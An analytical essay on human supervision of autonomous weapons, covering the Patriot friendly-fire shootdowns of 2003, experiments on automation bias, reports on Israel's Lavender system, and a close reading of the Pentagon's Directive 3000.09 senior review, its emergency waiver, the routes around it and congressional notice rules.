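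A minute is much longer than the time available in the 12-second example, and the inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had no reason to doubt the symbol, and they could not check it against the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide and not on those Iraq was likely to fire. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*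 (2004).

Commanders wanted a second look before each engagement, so they responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot.

Accounts of that night differ. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a battery nearer the front seconds later. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley, who led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the war, writes that electromagnetic interference had created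 a false missile track. He says the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired because the batteries were in automatic mode. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18.

Hawley's version is more troubling because the safeguard itself failed. An officer who did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in took a step meant only to prepare for a launch decision, and that step launched a weapon. In the official version, people did decide to launch, but they treated several reports as independent confirmation. If the same interference affected both radars, the second report added very little evidence.

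An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew how the engagement had ended. Central Command decided that nobody deserved disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, looked at the whole campaign. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, out of about 41,000 coalition sorties in the same sky. That is roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, an error rate that would look excellent in a test report. Yet the two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements because, as on the evacuated road, the wrong targets far outnumbered the right ones.

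The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and recommended more operator control. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army's own inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". He had warned the Army about such problems in 1992. A general at Fort Bliss described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better training should help, but Hawley doubts that it is enough, because people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works.

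The Army has since added oversight and put similar incidents into its training. In 2017 Hawley still reported the same kinds of mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Tightening the veto also weakened missile defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting.

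### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Patriot crews showed automation bias in 2003. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the US cruiser Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

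Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few features, practised five times, and then classified ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

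In the experiment, people changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of changing was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a little background, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems riskier than none, but the experiment measured only how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is the right response to good advice.

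Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%.

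The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets also scored higher in practice, and the public had three years of exposure to AI between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but could not adjust for every difference between cadets and other people.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this probably includes many rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it. I'd therefore put little weight on the figure as evidence of strong algorithm aversion. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the total for cadets, 516 rounds, is close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice.

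Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description did not indicate the adviser's accuracy in the experiment, though giving it weight would be sensible if it were true.

Two experiments on simulated drone strikes produced much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had carried. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants then decided, with no time limit, whether to fire a missile.

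| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance. Their initial answers were right more than half the time, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong.

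The results of these experiments most likely differ from the West Point one because the participants had nothing to check the machine's answer against. The picture no longer showed the mark, so they had to choose between an uncertain memory and the machine's confident answer, whereas the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The comparison is rough because the samples and measures also differ. Still, the Tornado crew had only a symbol to go on, which made them closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

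The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, time pressure made people rely on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

But the Patriot crews were professionals doing their own job. They trusted the system because their instructors told them to, and a survey experiment with no chain of command cannot reproduce that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even careful soldiers would make errors if procedures required them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

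### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Officers approving targets marked by Lavender reportedly faced the same time pressure in a different setting. The magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, first reported in April 2024 that officers spent about twenty seconds on each target and mostly just confirmed that the person marked as a militant was a man, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

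Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the important decision was the earlier choice of threshold, and a longer final check might have changed little.

This is disputed evidence of how cursory human approval can become when an organisation wants many targets. It is not evidence about autonomous weapons, because people approved the targets and ordered the strikes. The officers were not facing a missile 12 seconds from impact, so if they really had only 20 seconds, their superiors had imposed the limit, and better engineering would not have removed it. Checking that the target was male would also not have caught the main error, which was wrongly marking men as militants.

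### Monitoring in the new US doctrine

The US military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 would move people further from each decision. The doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg News reviewed the text and reports that it describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the text, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

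The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That assurance can be reconciled with the new doctrine chapter, since the assurance describes the present and the chapter describes the future. But the assurance does not define "critical", and it will be harder to maintain if that future arrives, because a system that acts under monitoring will strike a target that nobody has time to review.

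The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and raise the tempo of operations. In the timing examples, the 12 seconds would shrink and the six targets a minute would increase, leaving a supervisor less time to review each target. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. Useful guidelines would set a minimum review time and a maximum number of targets per supervisor, and specify what the weapon does if either limit is breached.

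Public opinion gives political leaders a reason to keep the assurance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

Some targeting experts want more automation to catch human mistakes. Software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The idea has obvious appeal after a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which the Pentagon has been investigating, killed an estimated 120 children. Automation bias would also favor restraint, because a person who defers too readily to a warning holds fire. Holbrook and colleagues found that people were more willing to change their minds after identifying someone as an enemy than after identifying someone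 as a civilian, which suggests that they would heed such warnings.

### Where supervision works

Supporters of human supervision can accept nearly all of this and still defend supervision for slow or small operations. In the hypothetical mission after the evacuation, the munitions should make about 2.9 identifications in the hour. At 15 seconds each, the supervisor needs about 44 seconds to review them, and she has enough time if the munitions circle until she answers. An alarm can save her from watching the screen for the rest of the hour, but it won't alert her to a change on the road that nobody thought to program it to detect.

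Defensive systems are a harder case. Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because people would be overwhelmed and get in the way. The supervisor then controls when the system is on, and for which threats. According to Davidovic, the commander of an Aegis ship can choose among four levels of autonomy, with full automation for one kind of threat and human approval for another. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, which left its crews few opportunities to influence an engagement. Although Patriot was defensive, it was not safe in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A ship's gun firing at missiles over empty sea has far fewer chances to hit the wrong thing.

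### When the link fails

An enemy can remove supervision, which is the most serious objection to relying on it. Davidovic's example is CODE, a US programme for groups of drones that work together. Its operator draws the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. But the more the enemy contests the radio spectrum, the more the drones have to rely on their autonomous functions, so commanders lose supervision where they most want autonomy.

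The outcome depends on what the munitions do without a link. Suppose that the supervisor on the evacuated road stops 80% of false identifications and mistakenly stops 10% of correct ones, and that jamming leaves her with a working link for only 30% of the hour.

| | Expected correct strikes | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Link works all hour | 0.81 | 0.40 |
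| Link works 30% of the hour, munitions strike without it | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Link works 30% of the hour, munitions hold fire without it | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With a good link, supervision prevents four in five wrong strikes with little downside. Under jamming, munitions that continue without a supervisor cause nearly as many wrong strikes as those that never had one. Munitions that hold fire when jammed are much safer, but the enemy could then stop most attacks for the price of a jammer, and few armies at war would accept that.

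Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable has a limited length and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot, so these drones suit single attacks better than group searches over several square kilometres. Relay aircraft can also temporarily restore a lost link, if they survive.

Someone has to decide before launch whether the munitions strike or hold fire if they lose their link to the supervisor. A commander would need a very strong reason to let them strike unsupervised on a road where civilians may appear. She might reasonably let them strike tanks on open ground that civilians have left, because a supervisor would have had few mistakes to catch there.

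## How the US weapons review works and what an emergency waiver removes

The Pentagon should settle what a munition does without a communications link well before launch, and the senior review is the obvious time to do it. In that review, three top defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. In an emergency, a waiver can remove both steps. The rules for the review fill a few pages, but the waiver provision is a single sentence, so its exact wording matters.

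### Who approves a weapon and what they verify

The Department of Defense requires three officials to approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, and one refusal at either stage stops it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary responsible for research in the first review and the under secretary responsible for acquisition in the second.

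For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a design it expects to build. For smaller programmes, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the armed forces acquired it. A prototype counts as fielded if a unit can take it into operations.

The officials mostly look at plans before development and at results before fielding:

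- *Human judgement.* The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement. Before fielding, the weapon's screens, doctrine and training must have demonstrated that they can.
- *Time and area.* The weapon must keep to the period and place that the commander intends.
- *Risk to non-targets.* The design and the plan for using the weapon must together account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.
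- *Testing.* Plans for realistic tests must exist before development. By fielding, the tests must have assessed how the weapon performs, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it.
- *Monitoring.* A system to catch later changes in surroundings, data inputs and use must be in place before fielding.
- *Reprogramming.* Tests must have shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.
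- *Legal review.* Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

Any AI in the weapon must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles at both points. The 2012 directive had 11 requirements, and the current one has 14. The additions that matter most for learned behaviour cover risk to non-targets, monitoring after fielding and rapid reprogramming.

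The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself. The three officials therefore decide whether an error rate is acceptable, with help from a working group whose members come from the offices of the under secretaries, the General Counsel (the Pentagon's chief lawyer), the AI office, the chief weapons tester and the Joint Staff.

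### The invented munition meets the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. Suppose the munitions in the invented mission are a new design.

1. *Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?* No. The design is new, and commanders will send it after a class of vehicle.
2. *Does it defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and against materiel only?* No. It goes out and searches for targets. (Materiel means equipment, as opposed to people.)
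3. *Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels under the same two conditions?* No.
4. *Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?* No. It carries a warhead.

A system that receives four "no" answers on the chart goes to review. If the officials do not approve it, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it.

The review could reduce the risk to non-targets. The developers would present an average error rate of 2%, but an official could ask for the separate rates in clear and poor views, which were 1% and 11%. The officials could then approve the munitions for clear conditions only, or on condition that they hold fire when the link fails. These limits would apply when the munitions are used, because US commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its approval.

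The officials could also ask who will check what the munitions hit. Three of the ten officials in the survey that KJZZ reported did not know, and a programme manager in the same position would struggle to show that a monitoring system was in place.

The review addresses the long gap between a weapon's approval and its use, but only if somebody on the panel or in the working group asks the right questions. It does little about the short gap between launch and strike.

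### The waiver, word by word

Paragraph 4.2 of the current directive allows a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". Any of four officials can request one: the under secretaries for policy, research and acquisition, and the Vice Chairman. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, decides. A general who wants a weapon quickly has to persuade one of those four to request the waiver.

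The paragraph doesn't define urgency. It sets no time limit or conditions, requires no written reasons, and doesn't require anyone to carry out the missed review later. A waiver granted for a crisis could therefore outlast the crisis unless the Deputy Secretary set an end date.

Any one of three officials can ordinarily stop a weapon by refusing to approve it. Any of four officials can request a waiver, and only the Deputy Secretary can refuse the request. The waiver paragraph does not require the requester to consult the others. If the Vice Chairman had refused to approve the munitions because nobody had tested them in smoke, an under secretary could still have asked the Deputy Secretary for a waiver.

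The 2012 version was tighter in several respects, as the Department of Defense's earlier text shows.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any of three under secretaries "or" the Vice Chairman |
| Ground | "urgent military operational need" | "urgent military need" |
| Legal review | Expressly outside the waiver | No exception |

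In 2012 the three officials who could request a waiver were the same three who carried out the review. The "and" in the list of officials most naturally means that they had to ask together, although a lawyer could argue that each could ask alone. If they had to ask together, any one of them who had doubts about a weapon could block both the approval and the waiver. Since 2023, a reviewer with doubts can block only the approval.

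Dropping "operational" may also have widened the grounds for a waiver. An operational need suggests forces that are fighting or about to fight, whereas a military need could arguably include matching a rival's arsenal before a war starts.

The drafters may not have meant to loosen anything. The Pentagon had split one under secretary's job in two between the two versions, so they had to rewrite the list of officials anyway. Horowitz told reporters at the time that the revision consisted of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. But officials in a future emergency will work from the text, whatever the drafters intended.

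The Deputy Secretary also signed the directive, in 2012 and again in 2023, and so could presumably have rewritten it at any time. A waiver is faster than a rewrite because it makes an exception for one weapon and leaves the policy in place for the rest.

### What stays in force

A waiver lifts the review requirements in Section 4 of the directive and the approval requirements in paragraph 1.2.c. The rest of the directive still applies, including separate duties on the armed service or agency that owns the weapon, which cover most of what the officials verify.

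| Subject | Still required after a waiver | No longer required |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Design and training that allow it | Proof to the three officials |
| Time and area | Testing, training and doctrine that give confidence the weapon will keep to the limits | Proof to the three officials |
| Risk to non-targets | A general duty to minimise failures | The specific duty to account for this risk |
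| Testing | All the duties in Section 3 | Results in hand before fielding |
| Monitoring | Watching for changes in design and surroundings | Watching data inputs and use, and having the system in place first |
| Reprogramming | Tests that confirm it is possible | A demonstration before fielding |
| Legal review | A review by the service or agency | Officials' confirmation that it is complete |

A waiver also removes the review's deadline for testing. Section 3 requires rigorous and realistic tests of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon but sets no deadline for finishing them. Section 4 sets one by requiring officials to verify the results before fielding. Other rules may still impose a deadline, and the services must have "sufficient confidence" in a weapon's behaviour, which is hard to have without tests. But a service in a hurry could argue that it was complying with Section 3 while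 using the weapon before the tests were finished.

After a waiver, the service that wants the weapon also decides whether it is ready. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester still provides a partial outside check, but he evaluates only major programmes and others that he or the department designates. A cheap loitering munition bought in a rush may not be among them. Hegseth has also roughly halved the tester's staff.

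A waiver does not remove the legal review, although the 2023 waiver provision no longer mentions it. Paragraph 2.9.c requires the services and agencies to ensure that lawyers review the intended purchase or modification of any such weapon under domestic and international law. The waiver does not cover Section 2, which contains that paragraph. The Deputy Secretary can therefore waive the officials' check that the legal review is complete, but not the review itself.

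A waiver might still weaken the legal review. Under paragraph 2.6, the General Counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons that services submit for senior approval. A weapon with a waiver skips that submission, so the service's own lawyers may review it without the General Counsel, unless somebody treats the case as a "significant legal issue", on which the General Counsel must provide guidance anyway. The lawyers would also have less evidence if the tests were unfinished. They cannot easily judge whether a munition can distinguish tanks from tractors without knowing how often it fails to.

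Paragraph 2.12.c forbids commanders to use an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval under paragraph 1.2.c. A weapon with a waiver has no such approval, and the waiver does not mention 2.12.c. Under a literal reading, the Deputy Secretary could clear a weapon that no commander was allowed to use. Nobody is likely to apply the rule that way, since it would make waivers pointless, but the gap suggests that the drafters did not think very hard about what happens after a waiver.

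### Article 36

For most countries, the duty to review new weapons comes from a treaty, Additional Protocol I. Article 36 of the protocol requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds that party.

The article has no emergency exception. A government at war may finish its legal review in days, but it must do so before fielding the weapon. This rule is stricter than the 2023 waiver read alone, but about as strict as the US directive as a whole when the waiver is read with paragraph 2.9.c.

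Article 36 is quite weak in other ways. It does not specify who conducts the review, what evidence they need or whether anyone outside the government may see the result. It also covers only legality, so a munition could pass because forces can use it lawfully on an empty plain, even though it would be dangerous near a town. The senior review covers monitoring, training and reprogramming, which the article does not, so a state that complies fully with Article 36 may check much less than the three US officials would.

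Because the United States has not ratified the protocol, the Pentagon's legal review rests on its own directives, which the Pentagon can change.

### Routes that need no waiver

An official who wants to avoid the senior review usually has several easier options under the directive than an emergency waiver. The directive also does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities.

A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review if its makers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. The invented munitions would be exempt, even with the same recogniser and error rate, if the armed forces bought them only to attack particular columns that an operator had picked out. Such a plan can quickly break down in practice, as in Tan's example of tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

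This route has some limits. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, such as a search mode, counts as autonomous and needs the review. Pentagon guidance must also require programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. But the service can make that decision itself, and the working group advises on classification only when a service asks.

The 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would attack only targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but its definitions have much the same effect, because a drone intended to pick new targets after losing its link counts as having an autonomous mode. The older rule was still easier to check, since an engineer can test what a drone does when the link drops more easily than determine what its designers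 intended.

Operator-supervised weapons that target materiel are exempt from the review when they protect occupied installations or crewed platforms against attacks that are massed or leave little time to respond. The exemption makes sense for a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. It also seems to cover Patriot batteries defending a base. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and those aircraft were materiel even though there were people in them, so limiting a weapon to materiel targets does not keep it from killing people.

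In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It is looser because the weapon need not be intercepting a sudden or massed attack. A supervised gun on a robotic boat that fires at drones diving at the boat clearly qualifies. It is debatable whether the gun would still be defending the boat if it fired first at a launcher on the shore.

Exempt weapons still need ordinary approvals, and the Pentagon is speeding those up for weapons that shoot down drones. A Pentagon release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes a memorandum directing officials to treat delay as an operational risk. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the Pentagon has used since September 2025.) Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving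 the information they need. Officials may grant interim approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to a central task force, but the release mentions no similar requirement for approvals.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that the defence secretary had reissued what appears to be the same memorandum. Ten days may be enough to assess a gun that fires at drones over a military base, but it is a short time to work out what a machine-learning recognition system will do over a city.

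**Non-lethal force.** Jammers and similar devices are exempt when they act only against materiel.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if the changes "substantially differ" from what officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of their approval. The changes may concern the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures. The directive does not define "substantially" or assign anyone to judge whether a change meets that standard.

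Machine-learning systems make the question harder because developers may retrain them every few weeks. Gregory Allen raised this problem in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary that predates the current version of the policy. He warned that requiring a new review after each retraining could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. Allen proposed that officials approve the process for collecting new training data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would trigger another review. He noted that car makers face similar rules on software updates.

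The 2023 wording allows something like this but does not require it. Officials could approve the invented munitions for use against armoured vehicles on summer farmland, along with any update that passes a set test. An update that taught the recogniser to accept tanks under metal sheds would then plainly fall outside the approval, because it would change what the munitions attack. If officials had instead approved "a munition that attacks enemy vehicles", almost any retraining would fall within the scope.

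**Experiments.** The definition of fielding excludes testing, exercises and experiments. Approval before development is also required only when formal development begins, so research can go a long way before anyone has to apply. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning science and technology work. The exclusion is reasonable, as nobody can design a sensible test programme for a weapon without building one first. It becomes a loophole if a unit fires experimental munitions at an enemy in a war. That would be operational use in any ordinary sense, but the people running the experiment would be the first to decide whether to classify it that way.

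### What the public record shows

No one seems to have submitted a weapon for the review in its first ten years. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the Defense Department "has even tried" to get a weapon through it, and he took this as strong proof of how rigorous it was.

He also reported evidence for a less flattering explanation, that senior officers misunderstood the policy. In 2021 an Army colonel who oversaw requirements for counter-drone weapons said that Pentagon policy did not let him take a person out of the loop. The policy contained no such rule, and expressly exempted some of the weapons his office dealt with. A four-star general made a similar claim about lethal force against people. Officers who think the policy forbids autonomous weapons have no reason to apply for permission to build one. A service that can call its weapon semi-autonomous doesn't need to apply either.

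The misunderstanding persisted in June 2026, when a Pentagon official said that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The record since 2022 is much less clear. DefenseScoop's *DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined in September 2023 to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's statements therefore don't show how many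 weapons it has approved, refused or waived.

The number of candidates is likely to grow. In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command focused on autonomous weapons, including drones.

### Notice to Congress

Congress has asked for the information that the public lacks. The 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The 2025 act added a yearly report, with requirements set out in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The first report was due on 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, those with a waiver, those under review and those that failed to get approval. It must also give the dates of the approvals and waivers.

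The 2026 act added a stricter rule. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of granting each waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. This fills some of the gaps in paragraph 4.2, because the Deputy Secretary must estimate a waiver's duration in order to report it to Congress. Unlike the yearly report, the notice requirement has no end date, and it covers any directive that replaces the present one.

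The 2026 act also expanded the yearly report, which must now list waivers of "any legal review" as well as waivers of the senior review. Congress evidently thought the legal review could conceivably be waived. This does not change the reading of paragraph 2.9.c, but it does show that someone was concerned about the missing words from 2012.

However, the waiver does not need the committees' consent, and they might not hear of it until the thirtieth day. If a unit flies the invented mission twice a day under the waiver, with ten civilian vehicles in the area each time, the munitions will have encountered 600 civilian vehicles by then. The unit should expect 12 wrong strikes at the tested error rate of 0.02, or 60 if smoke or a new camouflage has raised the rate to 0.10. The law does not require the notice to include any results, and the secretary may put details in a classified annex.

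Apart from the yearly lists, these laws do not require the military to tell Congress about the other routes. If a service classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, or a modification as insubstantial, there is no waiver to report.

### The order to update the directive

In the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed about 3 September 2026. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. Horowitz has explained that, until now, the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years.

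The memorandum doesn't mention the waiver, and its general instructions support arguments both for and against using it. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could easily describe the senior review as one of those barriers. But it also demands rigorous testing, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A recogniser that fails in smoke would not meet that definition, so an official could equally cite the memorandum as a reason to keep the review.

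The Arizona senator Gallego (2026) questioned in a letter to Hegseth whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He warned that an adversary might provoke an incident involving a hastily fielded weapon so that a host country would restrict US bases or overflight. He asked for answers by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. NOTUS reported that month that he had not yet heard back.

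As far as is publicly known, paragraph 4.2 still reads as it did in 2023. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, although it published the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which could contain rules that the public will not see.

A future version of the directive could drop the senior review entirely. There would then be no waivers to report to Congress, though the secretary would still have to explain the change to the defence committees.

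NSPM-11 contains a more limited waiver. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may make exceptions where national security requires them. No exception may last longer than a year, and the agency head must personally report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. This time limit is firmer than any that applies to waivers of the review for autonomous weapons.

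## Should an emergency justify skipping the review?

Suppose war breaks out while the munitions in the invented mission are still in testing. The developers have good test results from summer farmland but none from the snowy front where the army now needs the munitions. A commander asks for them, an under secretary takes up the request, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense must decide whether to waive the senior review.

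### What a waiver buys

The review can be quick, since three officials could meet the same afternoon. But the tests take time, and the directive requires the officials to verify the results before fielding. Without them, officials who follow the rule cannot approve the weapon, however badly the army needs it. This is the best reason for some kind of emergency exception.

Waiting can also kill people. In February 2005, Marine officers in Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 trucks with V-shaped hulls, which deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that Marine Corps officials had stopped processing the request that August, without presenting it to the council that could have approved it. Large orders came only in 2007, after Robert Gates became defence secretary. Roadside bombs were the leading cause of death among American troops in Iraq throughout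 that time.

The Pentagon then tested the trucks while shipping them. That worked fairly well in Iraq, where the trucks mostly used roads. In Afghanistan they proved too heavy and too likely to tip over on mountain tracks, and in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter model.

Testers' standards can also be too strict for wartime. In autumn 2001, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that the Predator drone was neither operationally effective nor suitable. American forces were already flying it over Afghanistan, and it became one of the best-known aircraft of the war.

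These cases support waivers less than they seem to. A truck doesn't choose targets, and a person aimed every Predator missile, so a hidden fault in either mostly endangered the crew or wasted a mission. A hidden fault in the invented munitions would kill people in vehicles that the software mistook for tanks.

A rough calculation shows what the Deputy Secretary needs to know. Suppose the munitions would prevent enemy attacks that kill two people a day, and each wrong strike kills two people. Suppose also that a unit flies two missions a day and meets ten civilian vehicles on each.

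| Error rate per civilian vehicle | Deaths prevented per day | Deaths caused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 4 |

On these numbers, the waiver saves lives only if the error rate in snow is below 5%. The calculation is crude because it counts every death alike, whereas the law of war limits harm to civilians. But it shows that the army can decide without repeating the whole test programme. If testers showed the recogniser 208 independent pictures of civilian vehicles in snow and it made no more than five errors, they could rule out an error rate of 5% or worse with 95% confidence. A recogniser with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test about three times in four. Drone crews could probably collect the pictures within days, so most emergencies would leave time for a short test of whatever has changed.

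Another argument for the waiver is that one named official, rather than a committee, is responsible for granting it. This matters more now that the Pentagon must give Congress its reasons. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would go further and require accountable individuals for each weapon that uses AI to choose or engage targets. However, making an official responsible does not make the weapon better at recognising targets. The service's other duties, such as legal review and testing, do more to protect people, but after a waiver the service largely judges for itself whether it has met them.

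Abolishing the waiver might also make matters worse, because officials in a hurry could turn to the routes that need no waiver, which Congress would not hear about. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest in *The NDAA* that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law while letting the Pentagon waive parts of it, since fixed rules may be too rigid or go out of date.

### Old tests in a new war

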